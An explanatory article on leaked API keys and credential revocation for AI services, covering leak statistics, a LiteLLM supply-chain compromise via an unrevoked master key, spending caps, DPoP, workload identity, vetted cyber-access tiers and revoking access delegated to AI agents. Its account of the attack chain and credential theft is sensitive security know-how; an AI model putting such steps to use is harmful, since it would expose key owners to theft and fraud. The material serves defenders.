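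The 64 per cent figure needs some discounting. It covers credentials of every kind, with no separate figure for AI keys. A "valid" key is one that the service accepts, but it may not give access to anything valuable. The sample includes only keys that worked when GitGuardian first tested them, so it leaves out any that an owner or provider had already cancelled, and the typical leaked key probably stops working sooner than the figure implies. GitGuardian also sells a remedy for the problem it is measuring. Still, only a very large correction would bring this part of the exposure down from years to anything like Google's 23 minutes.

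Some of these owners received a warning. When GitGuardian detects a secret in a change, it immediately emails whoever made the change, free of charge. It sent 2.5 million of these emails in 2025. If a key still works years after such an email, its owner either didn't read the email or didn't act on it.

Other leaks occur where public scanners cannot look. Of the incidents GitGuardian tracked inside organisations, 28 per cent occurred entirely outside code, in chat and ticketing tools such as Slack and Jira, where people paste keys while fixing an urgent fault. GitGuardian also found at least one secret in 32.2 per cent of private repositories, against 5.6 per cent of public ones, apparently because developers are less careful when they don't expect strangers to see their code.

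AI tools have added new places for keys to leak. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting models to outside tools, and popular setup guides for it show the user's key directly in a configuration file. GitGuardian found 24,008 secrets in such files on public GitHub in 2025 and confirmed that 2,117 of them worked. It also found that, over the year, code changes written with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, leaked secrets about twice as often as average. The size of that gap is uncertain, because GitGuardian's annual average for Claude Code, 3.2 per cent of changes, is slightly higher than the peak of its monthly series, 31 secrets per 1,000 changes. The trend is easier to believe. By December the rate had fallen to 13 per 1,000, about the same as for people working alone.

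Removing a leaked key from public view does not revoke it. GitGuardian searched code and software images that companies had left publicly accessible on their own servers, and found 80,000 credentials, of which 10,000 worked. Within weeks, about 18 per cent of the servers holding software images were no longer accessible, but some of the credentials found on them still worked.

### The LiteLLM key

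An AI company made the same mistake in 2026. LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that passes requests to many developers' models through one interface, and it often stores its users' keys for those developers. On May 27, somebody at the project put a configuration file into a public repository, and the file contained the master key to a deployment of LiteLLM's experimental platform for running AI agents.

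The LiteLLM team flagged the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key, according to *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (The Vanguard USA, 2026), which quotes the project's own analysis. The team did take the file down, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Alexander Martin, The Record, 2026).

On October 10, 136 days after the leak, an attacker used the master key to enter the agent platform. The platform held a GitHub token for proposing changes to code. The token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, and nobody had narrowed its scope, so it gave the attacker control of all the project's repositories. The attacker then obtained similar tokens from two engineers.

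Releases had also required approval from an account locked to a particular device, but earlier that week the team had relaxed the rule so that any engineer could approve a release another had started. Tech Trenches' *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three* quotes the project's reason, a temporary push for more frequent releases. The attacker started a release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

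The infected version, LiteLLM 1.107.0, reached PyPI, the main public library of Python software, at 11:39 UTC on October 21. It stayed there until 13:23, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026), and ready-to-run copies on another distribution service carried the malware until 14:20. Martin cites the cloud security firm Wiz's estimate of about 49,000 downloads. Automated systems often download the same package many times, so the number of victims may be much lower. The malware ran whenever Python started on an infected machine, even if no program used LiteLLM. It collected cloud logins and the sign-in files of AI coding tools, including Codex and Claude. On machines that ran a gateway, it also tried to copy the stored keys for model providers. LiteLLM's analysis, as quoted by Tech Trenches, describes the attacker's aim as "upstream inference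 API tokens", meaning credentials for running other companies' models.

About four and a half hours after the upload, the attacker was testing stolen AWS logins to see which of Amazon's AI models they gave access to. Wiz recognised the pattern as LLMjacking, in which criminals run models on a victim's cloud account and leave the victim with the bill. PyPI had removed the package less than three hours earlier. The attempts came shortly after nine in the morning on the American west coast, so a company there that read the warning on arriving at work might already have been too late. By October 26 no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

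LiteLLM first suspected that the attacker had used a recently patched software flaw, Help Net Security reported, and did not immediately connect the attack to the key from May. LiteLLM (2026) later acknowledged that some of its early statements were inaccurate or incomplete, and on October 23 it published the sequence of events it now treats as correct.

In this case the team noticed the leak and decided correctly, and then nobody carried the decision out. The 136 days that followed are about 8,500 times as long as the longest window in Leon's test, and no improvement in how fast verifiers learn of a cancellation would have shortened them. A simple check would have. If a member of the team had sent one request with the old key after the supposed revocation, its success would have exposed the failure. (At Google, a single refusal would prove less, because the next request might reach a server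 that still accepts the key.)

LiteLLM users needed to act quickly, but also to clean their machines before putting new keys on them. Installing a clean version removed the malicious release but did not revoke the credentials it had already stolen, so researchers told anyone who had installed version 1.107.0 to replace all of them. The malware also loaded tools for controlling the machine remotely, so new keys added before the machine was cleaned could have been stolen too.

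### Automatic revocation

The surest way to shorten the first two parts of the exposure is to avoid relying on the key's owner for them. A scanner first has to recognise a key, which is easiest when the issuer gives its keys a distinctive prefix. AWS key identifiers begin with "AKIA", according to Tenable's *Reducing the risk from misused AWS IAM user access keys*, and Anthropic's API keys begin with "sk-ant-". OpenAI's and DeepSeek's keys both begin with "sk-", so a scanner has to use the key's length or the surrounding code to tell them apart. For strings with no known form, GitGuardian estimates how random the characters look and considers the context. In 2025 it found 55.4 per cent of leaked secrets with detectors built for a specific service, up from 46.3 per cent the year before.

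GitHub's push protection scans code for known key patterns as a developer uploads it and blocks the upload if it finds one, so the key never becomes public and nobody needs to revoke it. GitHub also scans public repositories for the key patterns of companies in its partnership programme. It forwards any match to the relevant company, which can look up the key in its own records and decide what to do.

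Partners handle leaked keys differently. Octopus Deploy, which makes software for releasing other software, joined in 2022 and at first only e-mailed the key's owner. Colby Prior conceded in *Automatic API key invalidation coming in 2026* that an attacker could use the key before the owner read the message. From 2026 Octopus cancels the key before notifying the owner, and it accepts that this will interrupt some customers' work.

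By the end of 2025, the large AI companies had adopted policies for disabling or restricting leaked keys. Anthropic told customers that it automatically deactivates a Claude key when GitHub reports finding it in a public repository. OpenAI said only that it may disable any key it finds has leaked publicly. Google blocked Gemini keys that it knew had leaked, and Google Cloud by default disabled service-account keys that it found in public. Amazon attached a rule to leaked AWS keys that blocked some of the riskiest actions but left the keys' other permissions in place.

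Automatic cancellation works only for keys that the scanner can see and identify. GitGuardian found 113,000 DeepSeek keys in 2025 and cites them as an example of protection lagging behind new providers. It also holds 1.3 million secrets that it cannot test automatically, 17,000 of which it rates as critical. A key that malware copies from a laptop never appears in a public repository. LiteLLM's master key did appear in one, but it gave access to the project's own server, so a report to the issuer would have gone to the team that had already seen the problem.

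There is also a small risk of abuse, since anyone who has a copy of a key can get it cancelled by posting it in public. This risk seems acceptable, because someone with a working key can usually do more damage by using it, and a well-meaning finder gains a quick way to shut it off.

### Why owners wait

GitGuardian says leaked keys keep working for so long because teams fear that revoking them will cause an outage. The same key may be in a company's build system, several repositories and finished software images, and a contractor may have it too. Revoking it may stop programs that nobody remembers. After the Shai-Hulud 2 attack on developers' machines, GitGuardian analysed what the malware had collected from 6,943 of them and found that each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine. An owner who replaces such a key has to update every copy, or some program will keep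 sending the old one.

Fear of outages may not be the main reason leaked keys on public GitHub keep working, however. GitGuardian also reports that 54 per cent of the developers active there in 2025 had made their first contribution that year. Many leaked keys could belong to exercises and abandoned projects, whose owners would break nothing by cancelling them but don't know or care that they should. The retests can't show why keys stay valid. Fear of outages is a more plausible reason at companies, which have more to break and need more people to agree before cancelling a key.

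A short delay before cancelling a leaked key can be sensible. Suppose that cancelling it at once would cost the publisher $2,000 in lost work, that two days of preparation would avoid this loss, and that a thief who used the key would run up $50,000 in charges. If the chance that a thief uses the key is 0.5 per cent a day, waiting two days costs about $500 on average, and the publisher should prepare first. If the key is on public GitHub and the chance is 10 per cent a day, waiting costs about $9,500 on average, and the publisher should cancel immediately. The two choices cost the same at about 2 per cent a day. A delay of several months is hard to justify on any of these assumptions, because preparation takes only two days.

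Owners can also wrongly believe that they have replaced every leaked key. Attackers compromised LiteLLM in March 2026, and researchers later linked the stolen data to about 2,500 organisations. Some of the keys still worked nearly five months after the attack, according to the security researcher Kevin Beaumont, quoted in 24 Канал's *Понад 2500 жертв і терабайти таємниць* (2026). Affected organisations had said publicly that they had replaced them all.

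Credentials that expire quickly stop working even if the owner never revokes them. Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that runs AI models, issues short-term keys that last up to 12 hours, according to Trend Micro's *Check for long term API keys*. Such a key can't keep working in a public repository for four years, but it could easily still be valid after four and a half hours, which is how long the October attacker took to begin testing stolen logins.

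Owners of long-lived keys have less reason to fear an outage when they can suspend a key before deleting it. AWS lets each user have two access keys at a time, so the publisher could install the second in every script it knows about, deactivate the first and wait for complaints. If a forgotten invoicing program stops, it was still using the old key, and the administrator should give it the new one. Reactivating the old key, even temporarily, would let the thief back in.

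## Conditions attached to access

A leaked key does less damage if the provider accepts it only under certain conditions. The provider can restrict what the key is used for, where requests come from, how much they cost and who holds the account. It checks these conditions on every request, so they limit a thief even before the leak is discovered.

### Scope, network address and usage limits

The publisher's script only summarises manuscripts, so the administrator can give its key a scope that permits running a model but not reading stored files. The gateway checks each request against that scope. For an access token, the verifier can also check the audience, which is the service the token is meant for. The AI provider would then reject a token issued for the publisher's document store.

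The administrator can also list the network addresses from which the key works. A thief elsewhere can't easily fake a listed address, because the provider's replies would go to that address. But a thief who runs software inside the publisher's network passes the check, as does anyone else who shares its outgoing address. Address lists also suit servers better than editors who travel with laptops.

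A rate limit restricts how many requests a client can send in a given time, and a spending cap restricts the total cost. A rate limit slows the loss from a stolen key but doesn't stop it, since a thief limited to ten requests a minute could still send 432,000 in a 30-day month. A spending cap can prevent further losses.

### How Google Maps keys gained access to Gemini

An API key can gain permissions after an administrator issues it. For more than a decade, Google told developers that the API keys for services such as Maps were not secrets. The keys identified a project for billing, and Google's instructions had developers paste them into web pages, where any visitor could read them. Leon reports in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* that Google later let Gemini accept keys of the same format, and that when somebody enabled the Gemini API on a project, the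 project's existing keys could gain access to Gemini without any warning.

The server works out a key's authority when a request arrives:

services the key can use = services the key allows ∩ services the project has enabled

A Google Cloud API key can use a service only if the key's restrictions allow it and the project has enabled it. New keys were "Unrestricted" by default, so they could use any service the project had enabled. Suppose a publisher put a Maps key on its contact page in 2023, and a developer enabled Gemini on the same project in 2025. Anyone who copied the key from the page could then run Gemini at the publisher's expense and read files the developer had uploaded. If the publisher had restricted the key to Maps, it would not have worked with Gemini.

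Leon, writing for Truffle Security, searched the November 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found 2,863 live keys that gave access to Gemini. Their owners included large financial institutions, security companies and Google itself. One Google key had been on a product's website since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed. The search covered only archived pages, so the full number was probably higher. It did not measure how many of the keys thieves had used.

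Truffle Security reported the problem on November 21, 2025. Google first called the behaviour intended, then accepted it as a bug on December 2 after seeing examples from its own websites. It began blocking the exposed keys from accessing Gemini and announced that new keys from AI Studio, its site for Gemini developers, would work only with Gemini by default. When the 90-day disclosure period ended in February 2026, Leon had not yet seen a fix for the underlying cause.

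A self-contained token can't gain authority in this way, because the issuer fixes its scope when signing it. But this also means the issuer can't narrow the scope until the token expires.

### What a spending cap would have done

Early in 2026, one small team reported that misuse of its Google key had produced a bill of about $82,000 in two days. If the charges built up evenly, they came to about $1,700 an hour, and a hard cap of $500 would have stopped them after 18 minutes. Providers may count usage with a delay, so the loss can exceed the cap:

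maximum loss = cap + spending rate × counting delay

With a ten-minute delay, the team would have lost about $785, less than 1 per cent of the actual bill. (Requests already running could add a little.)

A budget alert is much weaker, because it sends a message but leaves the key working. Another customer reported charges of €54,000 in 13 hours. At that rate, an owner who read the alert eight hours after it arrived would have incurred about €33,000 in further charges.

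A cap also blocks legitimate requests once spending reaches it, so a thief can shut down the owner's service by using up the allowance. Separate caps for each project limit the damage. A monthly cap resets each month, so an unnoticed thief can then spend another $500. Caps don't protect uploaded files, which a thief may be able to download for almost nothing.

### Tokens bound to a private key

All these conditions leave a bearer credential usable by anyone who can meet them. A stronger condition is that the sender must prove possession of a private key by signing with it. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, set out a standard method, also known as RFC 9449:

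1. The publisher's script creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one.
2. It requests an access token from the authorisation server and signs a proof with the private key. The proof includes the public key.
3. The server issues a token that contains a hash of the public key, which is a short fingerprint that no other key is likely to share.
4. For each later request, the script signs a new proof containing the web address, the type of request, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token.
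5. The verifier checks the signature, compares the public key with the fingerprint in the token, and confirms that the other details match the request.

A thief who copies the token but not the private key can't use it if the verifier makes the checks DPoP requires. The verifier must refuse the token if it is sent as an ordinary bearer token. If the thief signs a proof with another private key, the signature is valid but the public key doesn't match the fingerprint, so the check fails. An older server without DPoP support would probably accept the token as a bearer token.

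A thief who also captures one of the script's proofs may be able to use it briefly. The verifier should accept a proof only for seconds or minutes, and can reject one whose identifier it has seen before. Detecting repeats is difficult when requests are spread across many servers that don't share a record of used identifiers. The proof also doesn't cover the body of the request. This matters for AI models because a client usually sends every prompt to the same web address, so the thief could attach a different prompt to the captured proof before it expires.

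*OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens* (Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, RFC 8705) describes how to bind a token to the client's certificate. TLS is the protocol that encrypts web traffic. Normally only the server presents a certificate, but under mutual TLS the client also presents one and proves that it holds the matching private key. The verifier then refuses the token if it arrives over a connection that uses a different certificate. Browsers handle client certificates awkwardly, which is one reason DPoP also exists.

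Neither method stops a thief who controls the publisher's machine. If the private key is in an ordinary file, the thief can copy it along with the token. If the key is in hardware that never releases it, the thief can't copy it but can make the hardware sign requests for as long as the machine is online.

With DPoP, the thief can also prepare proofs with future dates and use them elsewhere. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who makes proofs on a bank computer and takes them home to avoid the bank's audit. Each proof is tied to one access token, so the proofs stop working when that token expires. The server can prevent this attack by requiring each proof to contain a recent value that the server chose and the thief could not predict.

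The thief can sometimes use the machine to obtain new tokens bound to the thief's own key, and these keep working after the owner disconnects the machine. The owner should therefore cancel the application's tokens as well as clean the machine.

### Workload identity

Under workload identity, a program exchanges a signed statement of its identity for a short-lived access token instead of storing an API key. Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026) announced the feature's general availability on June 17, 2026.

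The administrator first tells the provider whose statements to trust and what they must contain. OpenAI gives the example of a rule for a program running on GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated jobs. GitHub must have issued the statement, and the job must belong to a particular repository and run from the main branch, so a job from an experimental branch gets no token. A rule that is too broad, such as one that accepts every repository in the company, would let a compromised side project act as the production system.

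Anthropic and OpenAI set different limits on how long the token lasts. Anthropic lets an administrator choose between one minute and 24 hours, with a default of one hour, but normally limits the token to twice the time left on the statement. If the statement expires in ten minutes, the token lasts at most 20 minutes. According to OpenAI's *Workload identity token exchange*, the company's tokens last at most an hour and expire no later than the statement, so in the same case the token would last at most ten minutes.

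These tokens are still bearer credentials. OpenAI doesn't bind them to a certificate or use DPoP, so a thief can use a copied token until it expires, unless an address list or other limit prevents it. When a program identifies itself with a certificate, OpenAI also requires an accepted certificate on each API request, so the token alone isn't enough. But OpenAI doesn't check certificate revocation lists when it exchanges a certificate for a token. If a company revokes a stolen certificate through its own certificate authority, it must also change its settings at OpenAI, or the thief can keep using the certificate to get tokens.

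Short-lived tokens can still have broad permissions. By default, a token from Anthropic permits the same actions as an API key for the same workspace. If Anthropic's software finds both an old API key and workload identity, it uses the key, so a team may believe it has switched to short-lived tokens while its script still sends the permanent key. Anthropic advises administrators to remove the old key everywhere, confirm which credential the script is using and then revoke the key.

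### Conditions on the person

Providers also restrict access by location and ownership. In July 2024, OpenAI began blocking API traffic from countries it doesn't support, including China. A network address gives a customer's rough location, but the customer can hide it by relaying traffic through another country. In September 2025, Anthropic extended its regional ban to any company more than half owned by firms from unsupported regions, wherever that company operates. Enforcing this condition depends on business records, because a network address doesn't show who owns a company.

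OpenAI announced identity verification with government documents in April 2025, according to Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model*. It applied the check to organisations that wanted API access to certain advanced models. The provider checks the documents once, records the result on the account, and relies on that record for later requests.

Both companies have since built tiers for people who test and defend computer systems. A model that helps a defender find a flaw can also help an intruder exploit it, so the ordinary versions refuse some requests, and vetted users get fewer refusals. In April 2026, OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), while Anthropic gave only about 40 organisations access to its Mythos Preview model. Anthropic's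 *Cyber Verification Program*, as revised on October 6, 2026, is much broader and lets individuals apply for its lowest tier. OpenAI calls its current scheme Daybreak.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Technical conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking of flaws | Individuals and organisations | API keys that expire within seven days; none from December 15, 2026 |
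| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests and attack tools | Organisations, up to 75 users | API keys turned off |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 users | API keys turned off; managed devices |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Malware analysis, checking of flaws and repairs | Individuals and organisations | Hardware security key for individuals |
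| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Advanced authorised tests and research on flaws | Organisations | Access enabled for each project; the GPT-6 Cyber model also needs separate approval and listed network addresses |

A security team with upper-tier access from Anthropic can't use a permanent API key, even if every member has passed the identity check. It must authenticate with a method such as workload identity, so a key found in an old file can't be used to reach the most dangerous functions. Anthropic's approval covers only cybersecurity, and safeguards on biological research stay in place at every tier.

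OpenAI requires individuals with trusted cyber access to use a hardware security key, which holds a private key that the user cannot copy. A passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager doesn't qualify. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* gave September 1, 2026 as the start date, though OpenAI later gave existing members until October 1. A member who turns off the required account security can lose approval and must then verify their identity again.

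These tiers let providers withdraw one capability without closing the account. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. If a customer exceeds the user limit for one of the upper tiers, all its workspaces lose the special access until the number falls. Changes to a project's access at OpenAI can take up to 15 minutes to spread, so this kind of withdrawal also has a revocation window.

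### Resold accounts, false identities and missing information

A verified customer can submit requests on someone else's behalf. OpenAI prohibits Daybreak users from reselling access or relaying other people's requests. Anthropic requires separate approval before a security firm uses its special access for clients. In the service it approves, the firm's staff operate the model and clients see only the finished work. User limits and address lists make large-scale resale harder, but they can't stop an approved employee from entering an outsider's request.

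Resale also undermines regional bans. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, and that resellers had helped companies get around its ban. A limit on each account would have stopped little of this, because the average was fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a normal customer could easily exceed. Closing accounts one at a time doesn't keep a reseller out either if it can open new ones faster, so the provider has to find what links the accounts, such as a shared payment method or similar prompts.

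Stronger identity checks make false accounts harder to create. Anthropic asks individuals for a physical identity document and may ask for a live selfie. For organisations, it prefers evidence it can check independently, such as a public register, and warns that a screenshot or LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. These checks work best against invented people and companies, and are much less effective against a real person who applies honestly and then works for someone else, because all of that person's documents are genuine.

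Some conditions depend on facts that the provider doesn't have. An order against Anthropic, for example, depended on nationality, which a card number and a network address don't establish. A provider that suddenly has to exclude people by such an attribute must collect it from existing customers, guess it from other data or cut off everyone whose status is unknown.

A provider can't easily check whether a customer has permission to attack a particular system. Anthropic asks applicants for Red Team Access to confirm that someone with authority over the system approves each test in advance. When a customer later asks for help breaking into a server, the prompt alone can't prove that the server's owner agreed. The provider can look for suspicious behaviour, but it still relies largely on the customer's word.

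### Privacy and fairness

Vetting requires applicants to give up some privacy. A researcher who publishes under a pseudonym must reveal their legal identity, and Anthropic also requires participants to let it retain data from their use of the models. That data may describe unfixed flaws, which would make it valuable to anyone who stole it.

Anthropic says it retains data to monitor and limit misuse. The argument has some merit, since a provider that keeps no records will find it hard to notice a pattern of abuse and withdraw access. Organisations with an exemption can already avoid retention for internal work, and Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control. Both concessions are for organisations, so individuals benefit much less.

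The conditions also favour established institutions. Individuals can't apply for Anthropic's two upper tiers or for Daybreak Red. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work to qualify for Red Team Access. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, described a researcher whom Anthropic's safeguards blocked in the morning and whom the company approved within three hours. The newsletter inferred that public work tied to an organisation helped applicants. This impression came from a few early approvals under a previous version of the scheme, but the current evidence requirements for the upper tiers support it.

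OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) says that advanced tools should reach defenders broadly, but "access should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". Anthropic says its ordinary models can review code and repair known flaws without special approval. That works well for most developers, but it doesn't help an independent researcher whose work is to show that a flaw is exploitable, and who may have no employer to apply on their behalf.

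People whom a provider rejects also have few ways to correct a mistake. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, and its support staff can't override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. Keeping the checks secret makes them harder for forgers to learn, but it also prevents honest applicants from finding out which document caused the problem. OpenAI has made at least one such mistake. After correcting a technical fault in its verification process, it removed Daybreak Blue from the affected individual accounts and apologised. Those users had to reapply, with no guarantee of regaining access.

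## Access passed on to agents and other services

A customer who passes every check can still give their access to another person or, increasingly, to a program such as an AI agent. An AI agent is software that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions, such as reading files or sending e-mails, and it needs credentials for the services it uses. Delegation means passing some of one's own access to another program or service. An agent can also delegate, by starting other agents or connecting an outside service, so anyone who later wants to withdraw the access may have to stop programs they didn't know about.

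### Sharing a key, issuing a narrower one or using a proxy

Suppose an editor at the publisher wants an agent to summarise manuscripts that the firm stores with an AI provider. The editor could paste their API key into the agent's settings. The agent would then have all of the editor's permissions, and its requests would look like the editor's. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, warns that an agent's actions often can't be distinguished from its user's in service logs. Agents that operate a web browser are even harder to tell apart from the user if they work in the user's signed-in session. To shut out such an agent, the user may have to end the session and sign in again.

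Anyone with the editor's key can copy it and pass it on. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) examine a security model in which people freely hand out copies of keys, and agree that nobody can take access back under it. An API key is slightly better because the provider can cancel it, but this shuts out everyone who uses that key, including the editor.

The editor can instead have the authorisation server issue a separate, narrower credential. Under the OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange standard, a program sends the server its own token and receives one with fewer permissions, which it can pass on. The server can record which token came from which and cancel one without the others. Karp (2026), in the mailing-list thread *Comparing capability systems*, describes this exchange as the basic way to narrow a token that is only a random string. The exchange requires a call to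 the server at every step.

Another option is to give the agent no credential for the AI provider and route its requests through a proxy that the editor can shut off. Miller and colleagues trace this method to work by Redell in 1974. In their example, Alice wants Bob to be able to use Carol, which could be a program or a file. Alice creates a forwarder, which she gives to Bob, and a switch, which she keeps. Bob's requests go from the forwarder through the switch to Carol. When Alice turns off the switch, it drops its connection to Carol and the forwarder stops working. If Bob has shared the forwarder with Ted, Ted loses access too, because neither of them had a direct connection to Carol.

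Programmers often call this arrangement a caretaker. Miller and colleagues used it to rebut critics' common claim that nobody could revoke a capability, which is a reference that also entitles its holder to use the thing referred to. Alice can end the access that the forwarder gave Bob, although the critics were strictly right, since Bob keeps the forwarder itself.

A proxy has to relay every request, which adds delay and lets its operator see all the traffic. If it fails, everyone who depends on it loses access. It also must not return anything that works without it, such as a direct download link in the AI provider's reply, because closing the proxy doesn't disable the link. Proxies are still useful with older services that accept only API keys. South describes a gateway that checks an agent's modern token and then contacts the old service with an ordinary key, which the agent never needs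 to see.

### Macaroons

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduces a credential that its holder can narrow without contacting the issuer. A macaroon is a bearer credential with a list of conditions, called caveats, and a request must meet all of them. An HMAC code at the end protects the list against tampering. HMAC is a function that combines a secret key with a message to produce a short code. Anyone with the key can easily compute the code, but working back from the code to the key is infeasible.

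Suppose the AI provider issues macaroons. It chooses a secret root key K and a random identifier, computes a code s₀, and gives the editor the identifier and s₀. The editor adds a caveat that permits only reading, and uses s₀ as the key for the next code. The agent receives the result and adds a caveat of its own for a sub-agent:

s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "action = read")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "folder = spring")

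The sub-agent gets the identifier, the two caveats and s₂, but not s₀ or s₁. When it sends a request, the provider uses the identifier to find K, repeats the three calculations and compares the result with s₂. If they match, the provider checks that the request only reads files and that the files are in the spring folder.

Suppose the sub-agent tries to reach the autumn folder. If it deletes the folder caveat, the provider's calculation ends at s₁, which doesn't match s₂. The sub-agent would have to send s₁ instead, but s₁ is the key that produced s₂, and HMAC doesn't let anyone recover the key from the result. Changing "spring" to "autumn" fails too, because computing the code for the new text also takes s₁. The sub-agent can always add a caveat, since this requires only s₂, but adding "folder = autumn" would make the macaroon useless because no file is in both folders.

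The restriction applies only to those who receive the narrower macaroon. The agent still has s₁, and a sub-agent that can read the agent's memory could take it. Macaroons are also bearer credentials, so a thief who copies one can use it within its caveats.

How a provider revokes macaroons depends on where it keeps the root keys. If it stores them in a database, deleting a key invalidates every macaroon made from it, however many agents have added caveats. It can instead encrypt the root key inside the macaroon's identifier. This removes the need for a database, but the provider then has no entry to delete, so the macaroon works until it expires unless the provider keeps a list of revoked macaroons.

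A holder can also add a caveat that requires fresh proof from someone else. For example, before passing its macaroon to a translation firm, the sub-agent could require a proof, valid for five minutes, from the publisher's own approval server. The firm can't remove this condition. The publisher can shut out only the firm by no longer issuing it proofs, and the firm then loses access within five minutes. The AI provider can check each proof without contacting the approval server or having any relationship with it.

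Macaroons take little computation. In tests by Birgisson and colleagues, adding a caveat took about 55 microseconds in Python and verifying a macaroon took about 96. A comparable design based on public keys would need a new pair of public and private keys at each step, and creating one took 54,000 microseconds. *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials* (López-Alt, 2013) formally defines the security of macaroons and analyses several constructions.

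Checking a macaroon requires the root key, though, and anyone with that key can also make new macaroons, so in practice only the service that issued a macaroon can check it. Madden (2024), in a presentation also called *Macaroons*, shows how to use standard OAuth fields as caveats, but lists the lack of a standard for macaroons themselves as a reason not to adopt them.

### What cancelling the first credential stops

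At 10:30, the editor authorises an agent to prepare the spring catalogue, and the agent starts two sub-agents, one to summarise manuscripts and one to arrange translations. The translation sub-agent stores a token with an outside translation service so that the service can collect new files from the AI provider every night. At 11:00, the editor sees that the agent has included confidential manuscripts and cancels the agent's credential.

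The agent, both sub-agents and the translation service now have access. In this example, if the provider uses tokens, all four received one-hour access tokens at 10:30, and the translation service also has a refresh token valid for 30 days.

| How the access was passed on | What stops at 11:00 | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses the editor's key | All four, and anything else that uses the key | Other credentials that somebody created with the key |
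| Separate self-contained tokens, with no record linking them | The agent's ability to renew | All four access tokens until 11:30; the translation service for up to 30 days |
| Separate tokens, linked in the issuer's records and checked online | All four | Nothing, if the issuer cancels the linked tokens |
| Macaroons with the root key in a database | All four | Macaroons made from other roots |
| Macaroons with the root key in the identifier | Nothing | All four until the macaroons expire |
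| A proxy | All four | Any direct credential or link |

Unlinked tokens are the most dangerous because they are easy to miss. By 11:30 the agent and both sub-agents have stopped, so the editor has good reason to think that access has ended, but the translation service can still collect files for up to 30 nights. Someone has to know about its refresh token to cancel it, and the sub-agent that arranged it may no longer be running.

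The best form also depends on how much the editor wants to stop. Revoking a shared key stops everyone, so it can't be used to stop the translation service alone. With separate tokens, the editor can cancel only the service's refresh token. With proxies, the sub-agent can place a second proxy behind the first and give the translation service access only to the second. Miller and colleagues point out that holders can build such networks to any depth.

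Cancelling the credential at the AI provider doesn't revoke access to other services. If the agent also has tokens for the publisher's e-mail and payment accounts, the issuers of those tokens have to cancel them separately. Without its model, the agent can't choose new actions, but the translation service doesn't depend on that model and can keep collecting files.

None of the six arrangements reverses what happened in the first half-hour. If the translation service has copied five confidential manuscripts, it still has them. If a sub-agent has e-mailed authors or ordered translations, the editor can apologise for the e-mails and perhaps cancel the orders, but both take further work. Separate credentials also let the editor find out which program did what.

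Sometimes only part of the chain should be stopped. A contributor to an online discussion, *Access control use cases*, argues that people rarely want to "revoke all the way down". When a company dismisses an employee, it usually wants to cancel that person's access but keep the work they set up for colleagues. If the editor had left the firm, the publisher might want the nightly translations to continue under somebody else's authority. After a theft or a serious error, stopping the whole chain first is safer, because any part of it may have caused the harm.

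*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a research design called VERA that represents delegations as links in a graph and can revoke one link at a time. If two editors had authorised the same sub-agent and one withdrew, the sub-agent would keep its access through the other. That works when an editor leaves. But if the sub-agent itself had gone wrong, the publisher would have to cut every path to it, and an editor who cancelled only one may not realise that it still has access.

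### Proposals for agent identity

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, January 2025) proposes three linked tokens. One identifies the person, one identifies the agent, and the third, a delegation token, authorises the agent to act for the person. The person signs the delegation token, which refers to the other two, for example by their hashes, so that a service can check that all three belong together. The delegation token should also state its conditions of validity, such as an expiry time or an address for checking revocation.

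As with other tokens, checking the address allows much faster revocation than waiting for expiry. But the three tokens cover only one step, from a person to an agent. A sub-agent would need its own credential, and the person's revocation would reach the sub-agent only if that credential depended on the same address.

South's OpenID Foundation paper followed in October 2025 and covered longer chains of delegation. It favours tokens that name both the person and the agent over having the agent impersonate the person. The draft *OAuth for AI Agents on Behalf of Users* describes one way to issue such tokens. If a token names the agent, the agent's access can be cancelled separately from the person's, but that doesn't by itself cut off its sub-agents. The Token Exchange standard lets a token list earlier agents in the chain, but only for information. A verifier that follows the standard therefore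 doesn't reject a sub-agent merely because an agent higher in the chain has lost access.

South calls revocation in delegation chains "largely unsolved", particularly when agents narrow tokens offline and pass them on. That seems too pessimistic for a single provider that keeps macaroon root keys in a database, since deleting a root key invalidates every token derived from it. South's description is fair for chains that cross company boundaries and for token formats whose signatures any service can check without contacting the issuer. In those cases, the issuer has no list of the agents holding the tokens and no certain way to reach every service that might accept them.

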